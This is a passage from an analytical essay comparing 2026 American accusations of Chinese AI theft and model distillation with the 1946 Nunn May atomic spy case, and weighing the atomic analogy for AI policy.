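There is no clear evidence that the accusations changed any US-China negotiation on AI. Trump's summit with Xi Jinping went ahead in May, weeks after the White House memo and the cable to diplomats. In July the Chinese commerce ministry asked Washington to honour what the two leaders had agreed and to strengthen dialogue on AI. In September it said the two leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI, and it offered "constructive and professional discussions" in the same statement in which it threatened countermeasures.

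AP expected AI governance to come up when Trump and Xi spoke later that September. The Next Web predicted they would argue about export controls and market access, not training data. The accusations made the public exchanges angrier and may have reduced what each government was willing to offer in private. But the two governments had many other disputes, and no published statement attributes a cancelled meeting or withdrawn proposal to Ding or to distillation.

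There is even less evidence about research exchange. The critics at the June hearing warned that broad suspicion of researchers would weaken American security, but their warning did not document any lost exchanges. None of the official statements on these cases identifies a joint project that ended because of them, though researchers could have become more cautious without anyone announcing it.

Britain's planned Manchester Compact is too recent to show much about how spying affects cooperation. The British Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November 2026, in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, that Britain would seek the agreement during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The compact is meant to cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Its stated subjects do not include spying, and there is no evidence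 that the American accusations shaped it. The accusations could still complicate the compact, because a government that fears theft may not want to disclose much about what its most capable models can do.

### How the cases compare with 1946

In February 1946 one Senate committee was rewriting one bill, much of which dealt with information. In 2026 Congress was considering several bills with different purposes, and the government could already prosecute theft and impose sanctions under existing laws. There is a closer parallel in the courts. Patterson had complained that the Espionage Act was hard to use without proof of subversive intent, and the espionage case against Ding failed because prosecutors could not prove what he intended for a foreign government. If prosecutors lose their appeal, Congress may face a similar demand for a law that requires less proof.

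The governments hid the Ottawa case for five months before it suddenly became public, whereas the AI accusations emerged gradually over more than two years, beginning with a public indictment. The release of Kimi K3 drew the most attention, but it was a product launch, and OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly accused Moonshot of distillation months earlier. Voters and legislators therefore had more time than in 1946 to absorb the accusations and hear the other side. Some of the evidence is still secret, since the House report has a classified annex.

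Groves wanted stricter control of atomic information, and the spy case helped him argue for it. Similarly, the American AI companies have a commercial interest in the charge that their cheaper rivals are built on stolen work, and officials who favour restrictions on China also benefit from it. Such interests are a reason to ask for evidence, but they do not make an accusation false. Groves exaggerated what Nunn May had done, but Nunn May was a spy. Most of the accusers in 2026 spoke under their own names, whereas nobody has established who gave the Ottawa story to Drew Pearson.

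The atomic spy was a physicist from Britain, an American ally. No ally is similarly implicated in the AI cases, and the accused companies belong to a rival with which the United States had no comparable partnership to interrupt. The closest equivalent to Britain is American business. The House chairmen found that American firms were widely using Chinese models and even helping to supply their training data, so a strict response would partly fall on companies at home. Unlike Attlee's government, those companies can lobby Congress directly.

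The senators of 1946 did not know about the Quebec Agreement, though a few officials could have shown it to them. The chairmen in 2026 were much better informed, with classified briefings, company records and advice from AI developers, but nobody outside the Chinese companies could tell them exactly how much distillation had contributed to those companies' models. The agencies' claim that distillation was the core is hard to reconcile with Fedasiuk's view that it explains less than Washington thinks. Legislators could choose a sensible policy against fraud without settling this question, but they would need an answer to predict how much the policy would slow China down.

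### Arguments over the atomic analogy

The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made one of the best-known arguments for the comparison in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought AI would soon decide the balance of military power and that American laboratories were guarding their weights and research ideas far too loosely. He expected the government to eventually run a project like the Manhattan Project. He also cited the graphite measurement withheld in 1940 to show how much a single research result could matter.

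Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, took a very different view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compared AI with general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which take decades to change an economy. They argued that governments would find it hard to restrict powerful models to a few trusted groups, because the knowledge to build them is already widespread. They also argued that trying to do so would concentrate power in a few companies, and they preferred to make society better able to withstand misuse.

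The cases give each side some support. Ding removed two thousand pages from one of the world's richest technology companies, which fits Aschenbrenner's complaint about security. If the agencies are right about distillation, secrecy is also more fragile than he suggested, since a company reveals something about its model each time the model answers a customer. But DeepSeek published technical reports on its models, and several Chinese developers released their models' weights. A rival that publishes so much is hard to compare with the Soviet Union of 1946. The House chairmen's fear that dangerous Chinese models are too freely available is also almost the opposite of the fear behind section 10.

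Another difference is that the 1946 Act rested on a government monopoly of fissionable material, while private companies own the leading American AI models and sell access to them. Washington therefore cannot keep the models' abilities secret without interfering with that business. Supporters of the atomic analogy can reply that advanced chips are now the equivalent of uranium, because they are scarce, physical and easier to track than ideas. That comparison is reasonable for training the largest models but weaker once a model is finished, because running a copy takes far less computing power than training the original.

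Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for general knowledge about how to build AI, which thousands of people already have and no law could easily take back. It is less persuasive for the weights of an unreleased model, which are specific files that a company can try to guard even if every idea behind them has already been published.
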